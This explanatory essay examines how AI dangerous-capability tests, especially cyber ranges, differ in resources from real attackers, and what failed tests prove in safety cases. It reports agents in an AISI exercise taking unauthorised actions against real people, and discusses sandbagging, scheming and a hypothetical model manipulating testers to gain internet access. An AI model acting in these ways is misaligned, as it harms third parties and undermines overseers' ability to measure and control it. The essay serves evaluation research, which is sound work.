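# Affordance gaps between AI capability tests and real attackers' environments

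## What a dangerous capability test gives the model

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or can help a person do it. The best-developed tests concern cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Ordinary benchmarks rank models by how many problems they solve, but a dangerous capability test has to bear on what a person could do with the model. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno calls a capability "dangerous" only if it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A model can explain uranium enrichment very well and barely weaken any constraint, because the person reading the explanation still has no centrifuges.

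The companies that build the models run these tests and publish results in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. Governments also run them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has been building a testing team since November 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Private evaluators run some tests too. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the security company's testing of a model for OpenAI.

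Test results can affect when a model is released and who may use it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level on its scale of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, and how it planned to open the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, together with its *Safety overview* (2026). The company also placed new restrictions on its own staff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption of the model's files, monitoring of all internal work in which the model used tools, and a period of limited access before wider internal use. Anthropic had been stricter in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of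 cyber defenders and providers of critical software. AISI and CAISI also test Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. No release decision depends on those results, but they help governments judge how far a capability has spread.

OpenAI found that Astra can discover and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The testers chose which tools and access to give the model, but someone attacking a hospital or a bank will make that choice for themselves.

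### Questions, agents and people

Question sets are the cheapest form of test. The evaluator gives the model written questions, for instance on troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, and a second model grades the answers against an expert-written rubric. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI valued such tests for their speed and coverage but warned against making strong claims from automated results alone, since the method does not resemble the way people use a model. Some question sets measure willingness to help rather than knowledge. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI gave the Chinese open-weight model 30 openly malicious hacking requests and counted how often it complied. Its biology set scored compliance and detail but not accuracy.

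An agent task requires the model to act, but a language model by itself only produces text. The evaluator therefore wraps it in a scaffold, which is software that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes and carry on over many steps. The most common agent task in cyber testing is capture-the-flag, a self-contained security puzzle that the model solves by finding a hidden string of text. When AISI (2024) first published results of this kind, its scaffold gave the model a Python interpreter, a command line and a way to edit files, plus dedicated software for harder puzzles. The best models at the time solved more than half of a set aimed at high-school students. Two years later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

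A puzzle tests one skill, but real intrusions string dozens of steps together. Evaluators therefore also build cyber ranges, simulated networks in which they ask the model to carry out a whole attack. An early range, from Meta's *Autonomous uplift*, had one attacking machine with a standard set of security tools and one target machine. Ranges have since grown to dozens of steps across several linked networks. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite goes further by giving the model current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the suite's 226 challenges and none in the top tier of difficulty.

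Studies of people working with a model are slower and more expensive. They measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other resources they already have. AISI commissioned one from the research institute RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 participants did on a series of hacking challenges when half of them could use AI. On the easiest of three complete attacks, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants. However, the differences were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. The models all dated from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what a novice could do with a current one.

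In all these forms, it is often hard to know how well the test task stands in for the harmful one. Biology is a clear example. No responsible evaluator will ask a volunteer to make a pathogen, so the test uses a safe substitute, called a proxy task. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on completing a multi-stage procedure. Writing a protocol evidently differs from carrying it out, and an evaluator who had run only one of these studies would have judged the danger quite differently depending on which one it was.

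### One cyber test from start to finish

In late July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, in a total of 122 runs. AISI regarded the exercise as routine, but in ten of the runs agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Because of this, the exercise is unusually well documented, and AISI's *Incident Report* explains both the set-up and what went wrong.

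Each run began in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software and sealed off from AISI's other systems. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, the machine ran Kali Linux, a version of Linux that includes common security testing tools. The model worked through a shell, a text window for typing commands and reading their output. It also had open internet access so that it could download more tools and work in conditions similar to those of a capable human attacker.

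The agent then received a task description. According to a summary by OpenAI (2026), one of whose models took part, the agent was to act as a cybersecurity expert, compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt named the networks the agent could attack and several systems it had to leave alone. It gave no rules for using the internet.

AISI had also switched off the models' filters, by arrangement with the developers. Filters are one of the safeguards developers use to prevent misuse, along with trained refusals and monitoring. Switching them off is common in tests of this sort, but a test described as "safeguards off" can leave other safeguards in place. When CAISI tested closed American models for comparison with GLM-5.2, it disabled the filters but not the trained refusals, so a model may still have declined a step that it could have performed.

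From there, no human stepped in, and a run ended when the agent solved the range or used up its budget. The usual limit is a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one). "The Last Ones", an older AISI range, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 had ten attempts at it, each with up to 100 million tokens. It reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

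Budgets vary a great deal, and different evaluators count different things. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 one million tokens for each capture-the-flag task, but this isn't directly comparable to a budget of 100 million because CAISI weights its tokens. Text that the model writes counts in full, new text that it reads counts at 23%, and all text that it reads, including repeats, counts at a further 2%. Agents constantly re-read their own history, and under this formula a model could re-read nearly 50 million tokens before the re-reading alone used up its budget. On another benchmark, CAISI limited messages instead of tokens, allowing 300 per task.

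Evaluators set these caps to keep tests affordable and results comparable, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains. AISI chose comparability over realism in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, where it limited every model to 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold so that it could plot a trend across several years. It acknowledged that this understates what the newest models can do. Internet access involves a different trade-off, because a connected model may look up the solution instead of working it out. CAISI caught OpenAI's GPT-5 doing this three times on a public set of 40 puzzles.

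Preparation time is limited too. AISI's 2024 scheme for pre-release testing allowed a few days for quick automated checks and several weeks for the deepest investigations. Part of that time goes to elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training to get a model to perform as well as it can. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that estimates the gains from elicitation to be comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

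### The same model in other hands

Whether these provisions are generous or meagre depends on who the attacker is. A threat model describes who might cause a harm, with what resources and by what steps. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, asks that a threat model cover the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and attackers ranging from novices to organised groups that intelligence services run or back. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, said of CAISI's work that "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

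A well-funded group might have several months to spend on one target. Musheno pictures such an attacker as already having some of the money, expertise, infrastructure and personnel it needs, so that the model has to supply only what is missing. The group could add software like that described in Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, which the operators of a state-linked campaign built to split the work into thousands of small tasks that each looked like ordinary security work. It could also retrain a model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's own open-weight model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, because an outsider could do the same. Choosing an open-weight model would mean giving up some ability, though perhaps not much. In mid-2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight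 models performed on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months before them.

The left-hand column below combines what range tests usually give the model. The right-hand column roughly describes a real attacker's environment, and few attackers would match every row.

| | A typical cyber range test | An attacker with money and months |
|---|---|---|
| Machine and tools | One virtual machine, a shell, a standard security toolkit, sometimes the internet | Many machines, bought or custom-made tools, the internet throughout |
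| Scaffold | Often a simple, general-purpose one | Software built for the campaign and improved along the way |
| Information | A task description that names the systems to attack | Long research into the target, its staff and its software |
| Computing effort | Up to about 100 million tokens per attempt | As much as the money buys |
| Attempts | About ten | As many as the target fails to notice |
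| People | None during the run | Specialists who correct the model and take over where it gets stuck |
| Model | As the developer supplies it | The same, or an open-weight model retrained for the job |
| Safeguards | Filters off by arrangement | Filters to evade, or an open-weight model with its refusals removed |
| Way in | Often provided at the start | The attacker has to find it |
| Target | A deliberate route to the goal, with no active defenders | Perhaps no route at all, and possibly defenders on watch |

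Researchers call the resources and opportunities in such a list affordances. Some rows favor the model over a real attacker. In "The Last Ones", the model starts inside the network, a route to the end certainly exists, and nothing happens if it trips an alarm.

A success under test conditions shows that the model can do at least that much, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound. Kimi K3's single complete run is enough to show that it can take over a small, weakly defended network once someone has let it in and told it to attack. A failure is much harder to interpret. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could not finish "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems. AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of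 the network. The model had been working alone, with a fixed number of tokens and no specialist to help it past the obstacle. When a model fails with the resources in the left-hand column, it is hard to tell whether it would also fail with everything in the right-hand one.

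## What an affordance is, and how a gap is measured

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. His *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on vision, gives examples that depend on the animal as much as on the object. A pond holds up a water bug but not a person. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one, and a seat that suits an adult is too high for a child. What a tool offers an AI model likewise depends on the model, so a command line offers far more to a model that writes commands well than to one that doesn't.

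By 2023 the term was in use in AI auditing. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) defined a system's available affordances as its "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world". The paper, written for Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models, distinguished these affordances from the system's capabilities. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. A model with no internet connection may be absolutely capable of browsing the web, but it isn't contextually capable of it. Reachable capabilities also include whatever the system could do with affordances it might obtain from its present position. For example, a model that can't add two six-digit numbers unaided has a reachable capability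 to do so if it has a browser, because it can open an online calculator.

A dangerous capability test measures only a model's contextual capabilities, meaning what it can do with the evaluator's resources, but the evaluator wants to know what it could do with an attacker's. A model's absolute capabilities stay constant when its affordances change, so a model that is harmless in one setting can be dangerous in another without further training. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommended an audit whenever someone proposes to expand a system's affordances, for instance by connecting it to the internet or publishing its parameters.

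Reachable capabilities complicate any list of what a test supplies. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a model that can act only through a text terminal but manipulates its testers into giving it internet access. A list of affordances can therefore describe only what the model has at the start of a run, and anything it obtains later is part of its performance.

What counts as an affordance also depends on where the model ends and its surroundings begin. Sharkey and colleagues count standing prompts and searchable databases as part of the system, so on their account a hacking manual in the prompt changes the system's absolute capabilities. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw a narrower boundary, though they regard the choice as largely a matter of convention. They identify a language model with the mathematical function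 that its parameters compute, and treat everything around it as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone is trying to spot forged vases. The narrower boundary makes the manual an affordance. It suits a comparison between testers and attackers because they may start from the same parameters and surround them with quite different things.

### Having a resource and using it well

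Elicitation is easy to confuse with supplying affordances because both raise the score. Two teams may give the same model the same affordances (command line, documents and token budget) and still get different results because one team is better at writing prompts. Scaffolds can involve both. A finished scaffold is an affordance, a resource that someone can copy or buy, while the weeks spent adjusting it to suit a particular model are elicitation.

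Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two kinds of elicitation by their purpose. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or retraining it, with a red team of testers playing the adversary. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model itself might act when inputs in real use bring out behaviour that the test did not. The main worry there is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging would also hide a model's usefulness to attackers, but extra tools would not fix it.

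Misuse is mainly a human-bounding problem. Redwood Research considers such problems fairly simple to judge when the deployment does not change, because evaluators can compare the red team's labour and skill with the attackers'. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists it represents, and each member is probably more skilled. The comparison gets harder as the rest of the world improves its methods. Redwood doubts that a developer could assemble a stand-in for the whole machine learning research community, and suggests repeating the evaluation as scaffolding and training techniques advance. A developer can act on a worse result if it hosts the model itself, but it can't recall an open-weight model after release.

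The comparison has to cover affordances as well as people's skill. A red team of a hundred contractors with two days and a basic toolkit might get less out of a model than one competent attacker with a year and a large computing budget, because the attacker's advantage in affordances could outweigh the team's advantage in skill.

### A difference between two chances

Let p(A) be the chance that a model completes a particular task when it has the set of affordances A. The affordance gap is then:

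gap = p(A of attacker) − p(A of test)

If a model succeeds in 10% of test runs but would succeed in 40% with the attacker's resources, the gap is +30 percentage points and the test understates the danger. If it would succeed in only 4% with the attacker's resources, the gap is −6 points and the test overstates the danger. Both rates have to be for the same model and task, and in the same unit. A chance per attempt isn't comparable with a chance per campaign, because the number of attempts is itself a resource.

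The formula also assumes that evaluators and attackers are equally skilled at elicitation. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of test runs. With the attacker's resources, the evaluators could raise that to 35%, but the attacker writes worse prompts and gets only 30%. The attacker's 10-point gain over the test combines an affordance gap of +15 points and an elicitation difference of −5 points. An evaluator who knew only the 10-point total would underestimate how much the same resources would help a more skilful attacker.

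Even the test's side of the formula is uncertain. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts at "The Last Ones" gives an estimated success rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 45%. The attacker's side is more uncertain still, because nobody can give a model to real criminals and count their successes. Evaluators have to estimate it by adding resources to a test and measuring how the score changes.

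Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, apply much the same idea to a single step of an agent's work. They define the value of a tool call as the chance of solving the task after the call minus the chance before it. They tested this by having two models fix faulty software in 25 tasks, with varying access to the software's logs, the developers' chat and their list of issues. GPT-5.3-Codex solved eight tasks with all three sources, nine with the logs alone and six with none. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nine, nine and five. The logs seem to have helped, but adding the other two sources didn't, perhaps because developers' guesses about a bug can send a model to the wrong part of the code. Differences of three or four tasks in 25 are small, although repeat runs gave consistent results.

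### When neither side has more

Sets of affordances often can't be ranked from restricted to generous. They are partially ordered, because one set is larger than another only if it contains everything in the other and something more. For example, an attacker may have months of time, custom software and a file on the target's staff, while the model in the test has its filters switched off and a starting position inside the network. Neither set contains the other, so the sign of the gap depends on the task. The model has the advantage if filters would block the one request that matters, while the attacker has it if the task consists of weeks of patient searching.

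Even when one set contains the other, the larger set can produce worse results. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions each, and the models got 98.2% right. When the researchers added a tool that covered the same subject but could not supply the answer, the models got 63.5% right. Grok 4.1 Fast's accuracy did not fall, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in fewer than 8% of trials. For example, Gemini correctly identified an anemometer without a tool, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information.

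Similarly, in *ComplexMCP* (2026), several models succeeded less often as researchers added irrelevant tools. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) offers the explanation that calling tools has drawbacks of its own, and that many of the apparent gains from tools are on questions the model could already solve by reasoning. The effect may be weaker in hacking, where *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) found little difference between a system with 30 tools and the same system with 115.

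Extra tools would not necessarily hold back a competent attacker. The models in Paturi and colleagues' experiment are old by the standards of late 2026, the questions were trivial, and one sentence of instruction recovered most of the lost answers. An attacker could write that sentence or remove the tool. Someone who always knows which resources to ignore can never do worse with more of them. But learning which to ignore takes skill and trial runs, so an evaluator who gives a model every available tool and tests it once may underestimate what it can do.

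### Resources in combination

Evaluators have good reason to compare whole sets of affordances, as the formula does, instead of testing each affordance separately. Suppose a model is attacking a simulated network, and the evaluator can give it an attack toolkit, a larger token budget, or both. The figures in this example are invented.

| Resources supplied | Chance of success | Gain over baseline |
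|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3% | |
| Toolkit alone | 8% | 5 points |
| Larger budget alone | 10% | 7 points |
| Both | 60% | 57 points |

An evaluator who tested the toolkit and the budget separately would add their gains of 5 and 7 points to the 3% baseline and predict a 15% success rate with both. The actual rate is 60%. Statisticians call the 45-point difference an interaction and calculate it as p(both) − p(toolkit) − p(budget) + p(neither), or 60 − 8 − 10 + 3. Multiplying the gains also gives too low a prediction. The toolkit makes success about 2.7 times as likely and the budget about 3.3 times, which together would give 27%.

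A pattern like this could easily arise because each resource removes only one obstacle. The toolkit might produce long scan results that use up a small budget before the model can act on them. With a large budget but no toolkit, the model might use its tokens to write poor tools.

Removing resources one at a time from the full set creates the opposite problem. The chance falls by 50 points without the toolkit and by 52 without the larger budget, yet the two together added only 57. There is no correct way to divide those 57 points between them.

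Sometimes one resource can replace another. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes hacking tests in which evaluators took away basic tools such as the Python interpreter and the command line. Performance fell only slightly, because the agents generally found simple workarounds, though they used more tokens. The agents could reach the same functions another way and had enough tokens to do it, so the small drop doesn't show that a command line is unimportant.

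*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists testing components separately as one way evaluation can fail, since important behaviour may emerge only when they are combined. But testing every combination is rarely practical. Ten resources, each either present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, or 10,240 runs at ten attempts each. Adding the resources one at a time takes eleven settings, or 110 runs. An evaluator who can't run the full set has to choose the combinations that a plausible attacker would have.

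### Experts, safeguards and defenders

Some conditions that affect an attack are hard to classify. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Under the heading "model affordances and other systemic risk sources", the Code's text in *AI Act Documents* includes tools and computing power, the balance between offence and defence, and the vulnerability of the environment that a model might affect. A developer looking for sources of risk should consider all of these. Measuring a gap, though, requires separating what an attacker can supply from what depends on the target.

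An attacker can supply a human expert at the keyboard, so the expert is an affordance of the model. Gibson thought that other people and animals offer the richest affordances, and Sharkey and colleagues count the people looking at a monitor among the interfaces through which a model acts. But when an expert helps, a success can't be credited to the model alone. Harding and Sharadin separate the claim that a model can create malware from the claim that an inexperienced programmer can create malware using the model. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time alone and 50% with an expert. The expert raises the model's success rate by 40 percentage points. But if the expert would have succeeded 45% of the time without any AI, the model has given the expert an uplift of only 5 points. An evaluator who adds an expert to the test therefore also needs to know how the expert does alone.

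Whether disabling a safeguard gives a model a new affordance depends on where the safeguard was. Filters sit outside the model and block certain requests or answers. Sharkey and colleagues treat them as limits on affordances, so switching one off adds an affordance. Trained refusals are in the model's parameters. Sharkey and colleagues class a refusal as a propensity, a tendency to behave one way rather than another, because a prompt that gets around it shows that the model already had the ability. Getting past a refusal is therefore elicitation. CAISI's filters-off tests of closed American models expanded the models' affordances but left the refusals in place, so the elicitation was incomplete. An attacker who uses the same models through the ordinary service still faces the filters, which pushes the gap in the negative direction.

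An absent defender is a feature of the target and doesn't count toward the affordance gap, which compares two sets of resources against the same target. This holds even though an unguarded network could be said to afford intrusion in Gibson's sense. If a model takes over an unguarded network in 40% of runs and a guarded one in 10%, with identical resources each time, the affordance gap is zero and the whole 30-point difference comes from the target. To address that difference, the evaluator would have to build a more realistic range instead of changing what the model receives. Attackers can look for victims without defenders, and the time and tools for that search are affordances, but the lack of defenders is still a feature of the target.

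"The Last Ones" gives the model both kinds of advantage. Starting inside the network is an affordance, because a real attacker might buy or steal that access. The guaranteed route and the unanswered alarms are features of the target.

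## The argument from a failed test to a safe model

When a model fails a dangerous capability test, its developer would like to conclude that attackers using it will fail too. Engineers in other industries present such conclusions in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and AI developers have begun using them in the last few years. The simplest version for an AI model is an inability argument. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines this as arguing that the model could not perform the dangerous action even if it were motivated to and nothing else prevented it.

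Developers often rely on such an argument without writing it down. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks, try to get the model to do them, and hold the model back if it succeeds. If it fails, they assume it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to release. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind that last step and justify them to outside experts.

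For misuse, the argument has four premises. Let A be the affordances in the test and B the affordances of an attacker.

1. The model failed the test task with A.
2. A is at least as good as B, for every relevant attacker.
3. Extra resources never make the model less likely to succeed.
4. The test task is no harder than the real one.

It follows that the model will also fail in the hands of every relevant attacker. In terms of chances of success:

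p(real task, B) ≤ p(test task, B) ≤ p(test task, A) ≈ 0

An attacker does no better at the real task than at the test task, because the test task is no harder. The attacker also does no better at the test task than the evaluators did, because the evaluators had resources at least as good and the extra ones did not worsen their performance. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

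The third premise is sometimes false. In the experiment by Paturi and colleagues, an irrelevant tool cut the models' accuracy by more than a third. Evaluators can guard against this by repeating the test with fewer tools and counting the best result.

The fourth premise fails when there is an easier route to the harm than the one the evaluators tested. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned in part that such harm would take the stealth of a top human expert, which the model lacked. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, replied that severe harm can happen without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines.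 Nobody had hidden anything, but the update went out through a privileged channel and ordinary checks failed to stop it.

Evaluators can investigate these premises by running more tests or studying the task. The second premise also depends on what other people have, which evaluators cannot learn by testing the model.

### When evaluators have more than attackers

Barnett and Thiergart's other 2024 paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, says that evaluators testing for misuse must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. This standard is demanding, but it is easier to meet if evaluators have resources that attackers can't get. A developer can give its testers a version of the model without safety training and let them fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the dangerous task). The public gets only the finished model, through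 a service that the developer monitors. If the testers' version still fails at the task, someone with the same tools will probably also fail using the public version, which refuses dangerous requests.

The testers keep this advantage only until someone steals the model's files or the developer publishes them, which for an open-weight model happens on the day of release. Attackers can then remove the safety training and fine-tune the model themselves. A safety case that depends on the testers' advantage therefore also assumes that the developer can keep the files secure. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that no leading company was close to withstanding an attack by a determined state.

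Even if the model's files are secure, a failed test doesn't show that the model is safe, because an intelligence service limited to the public model might still have two years and a private list of flaws in its target's software. The testers have an unrestricted model, but whether that outweighs those advantages depends on how much the time and the flaws would help the attacker, which is hard for the testers to judge because they have never seen the list.

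Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outperform amateurs but not necessarily states, whose full abilities are classified. They give one reason to worry less about states, which is that a state may find it easier to use its existing specialists than to spend months improving the performance of a model that is no better than they are. This is less reassuring than it was in 2024, because OpenAI's Astra can now find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Even in 2024, Barnett and Thiergart made an exception for weaker models that could automate attacks on a large scale.

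Evaluators also cannot tell when they have supplied enough affordances. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of one type of software flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt. Until someone built that scaffold, evaluators could easily have mistaken 5% for the model's limit.

### Affordances in a cyber safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, sets out a full inability argument for hacking. Its top claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and it divides this into claims about particular attackers, methods and targets. One is that the model can't raise a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure.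 Evaluators then choose proxy tasks, set a pass mark for each and run the tests.

Affordances first come in with the definitions of the attackers, which give each one a budget for an operation.

| Attacker | Money | Time | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Up to $1,000 | Several weeks | Commercial models and basic AI-enabled tools |
| Cybersecurity apprentice, with one to three years' experience | Up to $1,000 | Several weeks | The same |
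| Moderately resourced state, or a company that sells intrusions | $1 million to $10 million | Several months | Specialised scaffolds and tools, proprietary information |
| Well-resourced state | $10 million to $1 billion | Years | Models fine-tuned on private data, specialised scaffolds, expert supervision |

Affordances also matter when the developer defends its choice of proxy tasks. The tasks must predict success in a "realistic setting", which Goemans and colleagues define partly by the affordances an attacker may have, such as a computing budget and internet access.

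The argument also requires the developer to show that it tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. Its effort has to match what the relevant attacker could foreseeably manage. Light effort may be enough if the attacker is a novice, but for a state attacker, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to add tools and scaffolds, fine-tune the model, and continue until further work brings little improvement. They treat all of this as elicitation, so a missing tool counts as the same kind of failing as a badly written prompt.

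In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason why a claim might be false. Goemans and colleagues list several, two of which apply directly to the second premise: some people keep improved scaffolds and prompts to themselves, and a state may have a private database of vulnerabilities on which to train the model. The proposed remedy for both is a conservative pass mark, set so low that a model could perform somewhat better for an attacker without becoming dangerous. But to set the mark, a developer needs some idea of how large the improvement could be. A margin of 10 or 20 percentage points would not have covered GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71%.

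Another weakness of the template is that its reasoning about which risks to test suits abilities better than resources. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the "easiest" risks, those that require the least sophisticated abilities, because a model that can't enable a basic attack is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. But the attackers in the easiest scenarios also have the smallest budgets, so a model that does little for an analyst with $1,000 might do a lot for an intrusion company with $10 million and its own scaffold.

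### How much a failed test proves

A failed test can lower the probability that a model is dangerous without proving that it is safe. Suppose that, before the test, a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous in an attacker's hands, so that out of 1,000 such models, 300 are dangerous and 700 are harmless. Suppose also that the test never gives a false alarm, so all 700 harmless models fail it.

If the test misses a real danger one time in ten, 730 models fail it: the 700 harmless ones and 30 dangerous ones. A model that fails therefore has a 30 in 730 chance of being dangerous, or about 4%. If the test misses six dangers in ten, 880 models fail it and 180 of them are dangerous, which is about 20%. With p for the initial probability and m for the miss rate, the general formula is:

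probability of danger after a failed test = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Affordances affect a test's miss rate, which is the chance that a dangerous model fails the test. A model might be dangerous with an attacker's resources, but an evaluator tests it with their own. If the evaluator runs ten independent tests, the chance that the model fails all ten depends on how often it succeeds under test conditions.

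| Success rate per test run | Chance that all ten runs fail | Probability of danger after ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 4% |
| 5% | 60% | 20% |
| 0% | 100% | 30% |

In the bottom row, the test leaves out something the task requires. The model can't succeed however often it tries, so its failure leaves the probability at the initial 30%.

A second test helps only if it can catch dangerous models that the first one missed. Two independent tests that each miss six in ten dangerous models would together miss 36%, which lowers the probability that the model is dangerous to about 13%. If both tests leave out the same tool, they may miss exactly the same models, in which case the probability stays at 20%. To get it below 1%, a developer would need a miss rate of less than about one in 42.

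False alarms make much less difference here. If the more sensitive test also wrongly flagged 100 of the harmless models, the 30 dangerous models it missed would be among 630 failures instead of 730, and the probability that a model that fails is dangerous would rise only from 4% to 5%. False alarms matter a great deal when a model passes, because a generous test may exaggerate what a real attacker could do.

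Nobody knows the miss rate of a real test. Barrett, Bloomfield and the other reviewers of the DeepMind safety case considered putting numbers on its evidence but published only verbal grades, because the numerical estimates were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They judged that the failed tests gave "moderate" support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only "weak" support to the claim that it lacked them in deployment. One of their objections was that DeepMind had not said whether the system was the bare language model or the model with its tools, memory and accumulated context.

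### A release outlasts its test

The miss rate also changes after the test, because attackers' tools improve. A developer might correctly judge in January that its testers have better scaffolds than any criminal group. By June, someone may have published a better scaffold than the testers used. The model hasn't changed and the test result is still accurate, but the second premise is now false.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model how far a danger can grow before tests pick it up. They place AI systems on a single scale of danger and give the tests a sensitivity at each level. Their estimate of a system's danger is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high. If sensitivity is constant at r, and a system has gone a distance d past some threshold, the chance that the tests have not yet shown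 it to be over the threshold is:

chance of a miss = e^(−rd)

With r = 1, a system one unit past the threshold escapes detection 37% of the time, and a system two units past it 14% of the time. If the sensitivity is halved, a system has to go twice as far past the threshold before the tests are equally likely to catch it. Bova and colleagues mainly have new and more capable systems in mind, but a better scaffold could move an old model up the same scale. The single scale is a simplification, because one model may be more dangerous than another with one set of tools and less dangerous with a different set.

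Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety engineering tradition, have a broader complaint about AI safety cases, including the Goemans template. They argue that developers call a model safe because they looked for problems just before release and found none. Aircraft makers also test their planes, but their safety case rests mainly on engineering decisions made throughout development, and they update it until the aircraft is retired.

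The comparison is only partly fair, because AI developers have less evidence from the design to offer than an aircraft maker does. As Barnett and Thiergart observe, they don't design a model's abilities one by one, and often learn what a model can do only by testing it. But they can still keep a safety case up to date, and Goemans and colleagues provide for this. They have the developer watch for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case when circumstances change and keep an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. They concede that harm may come faster than the response, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

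### Anthropic's doubts in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) shows that the argument has become hard to sustain. The company tested several versions of the model from different stages of training, including some without safeguards, and used the highest score any version achieved. The testers therefore had access to versions that ordinary users lack. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross its next threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, partly because the model made critical errors in a trial with experts that left protocols unworkable.

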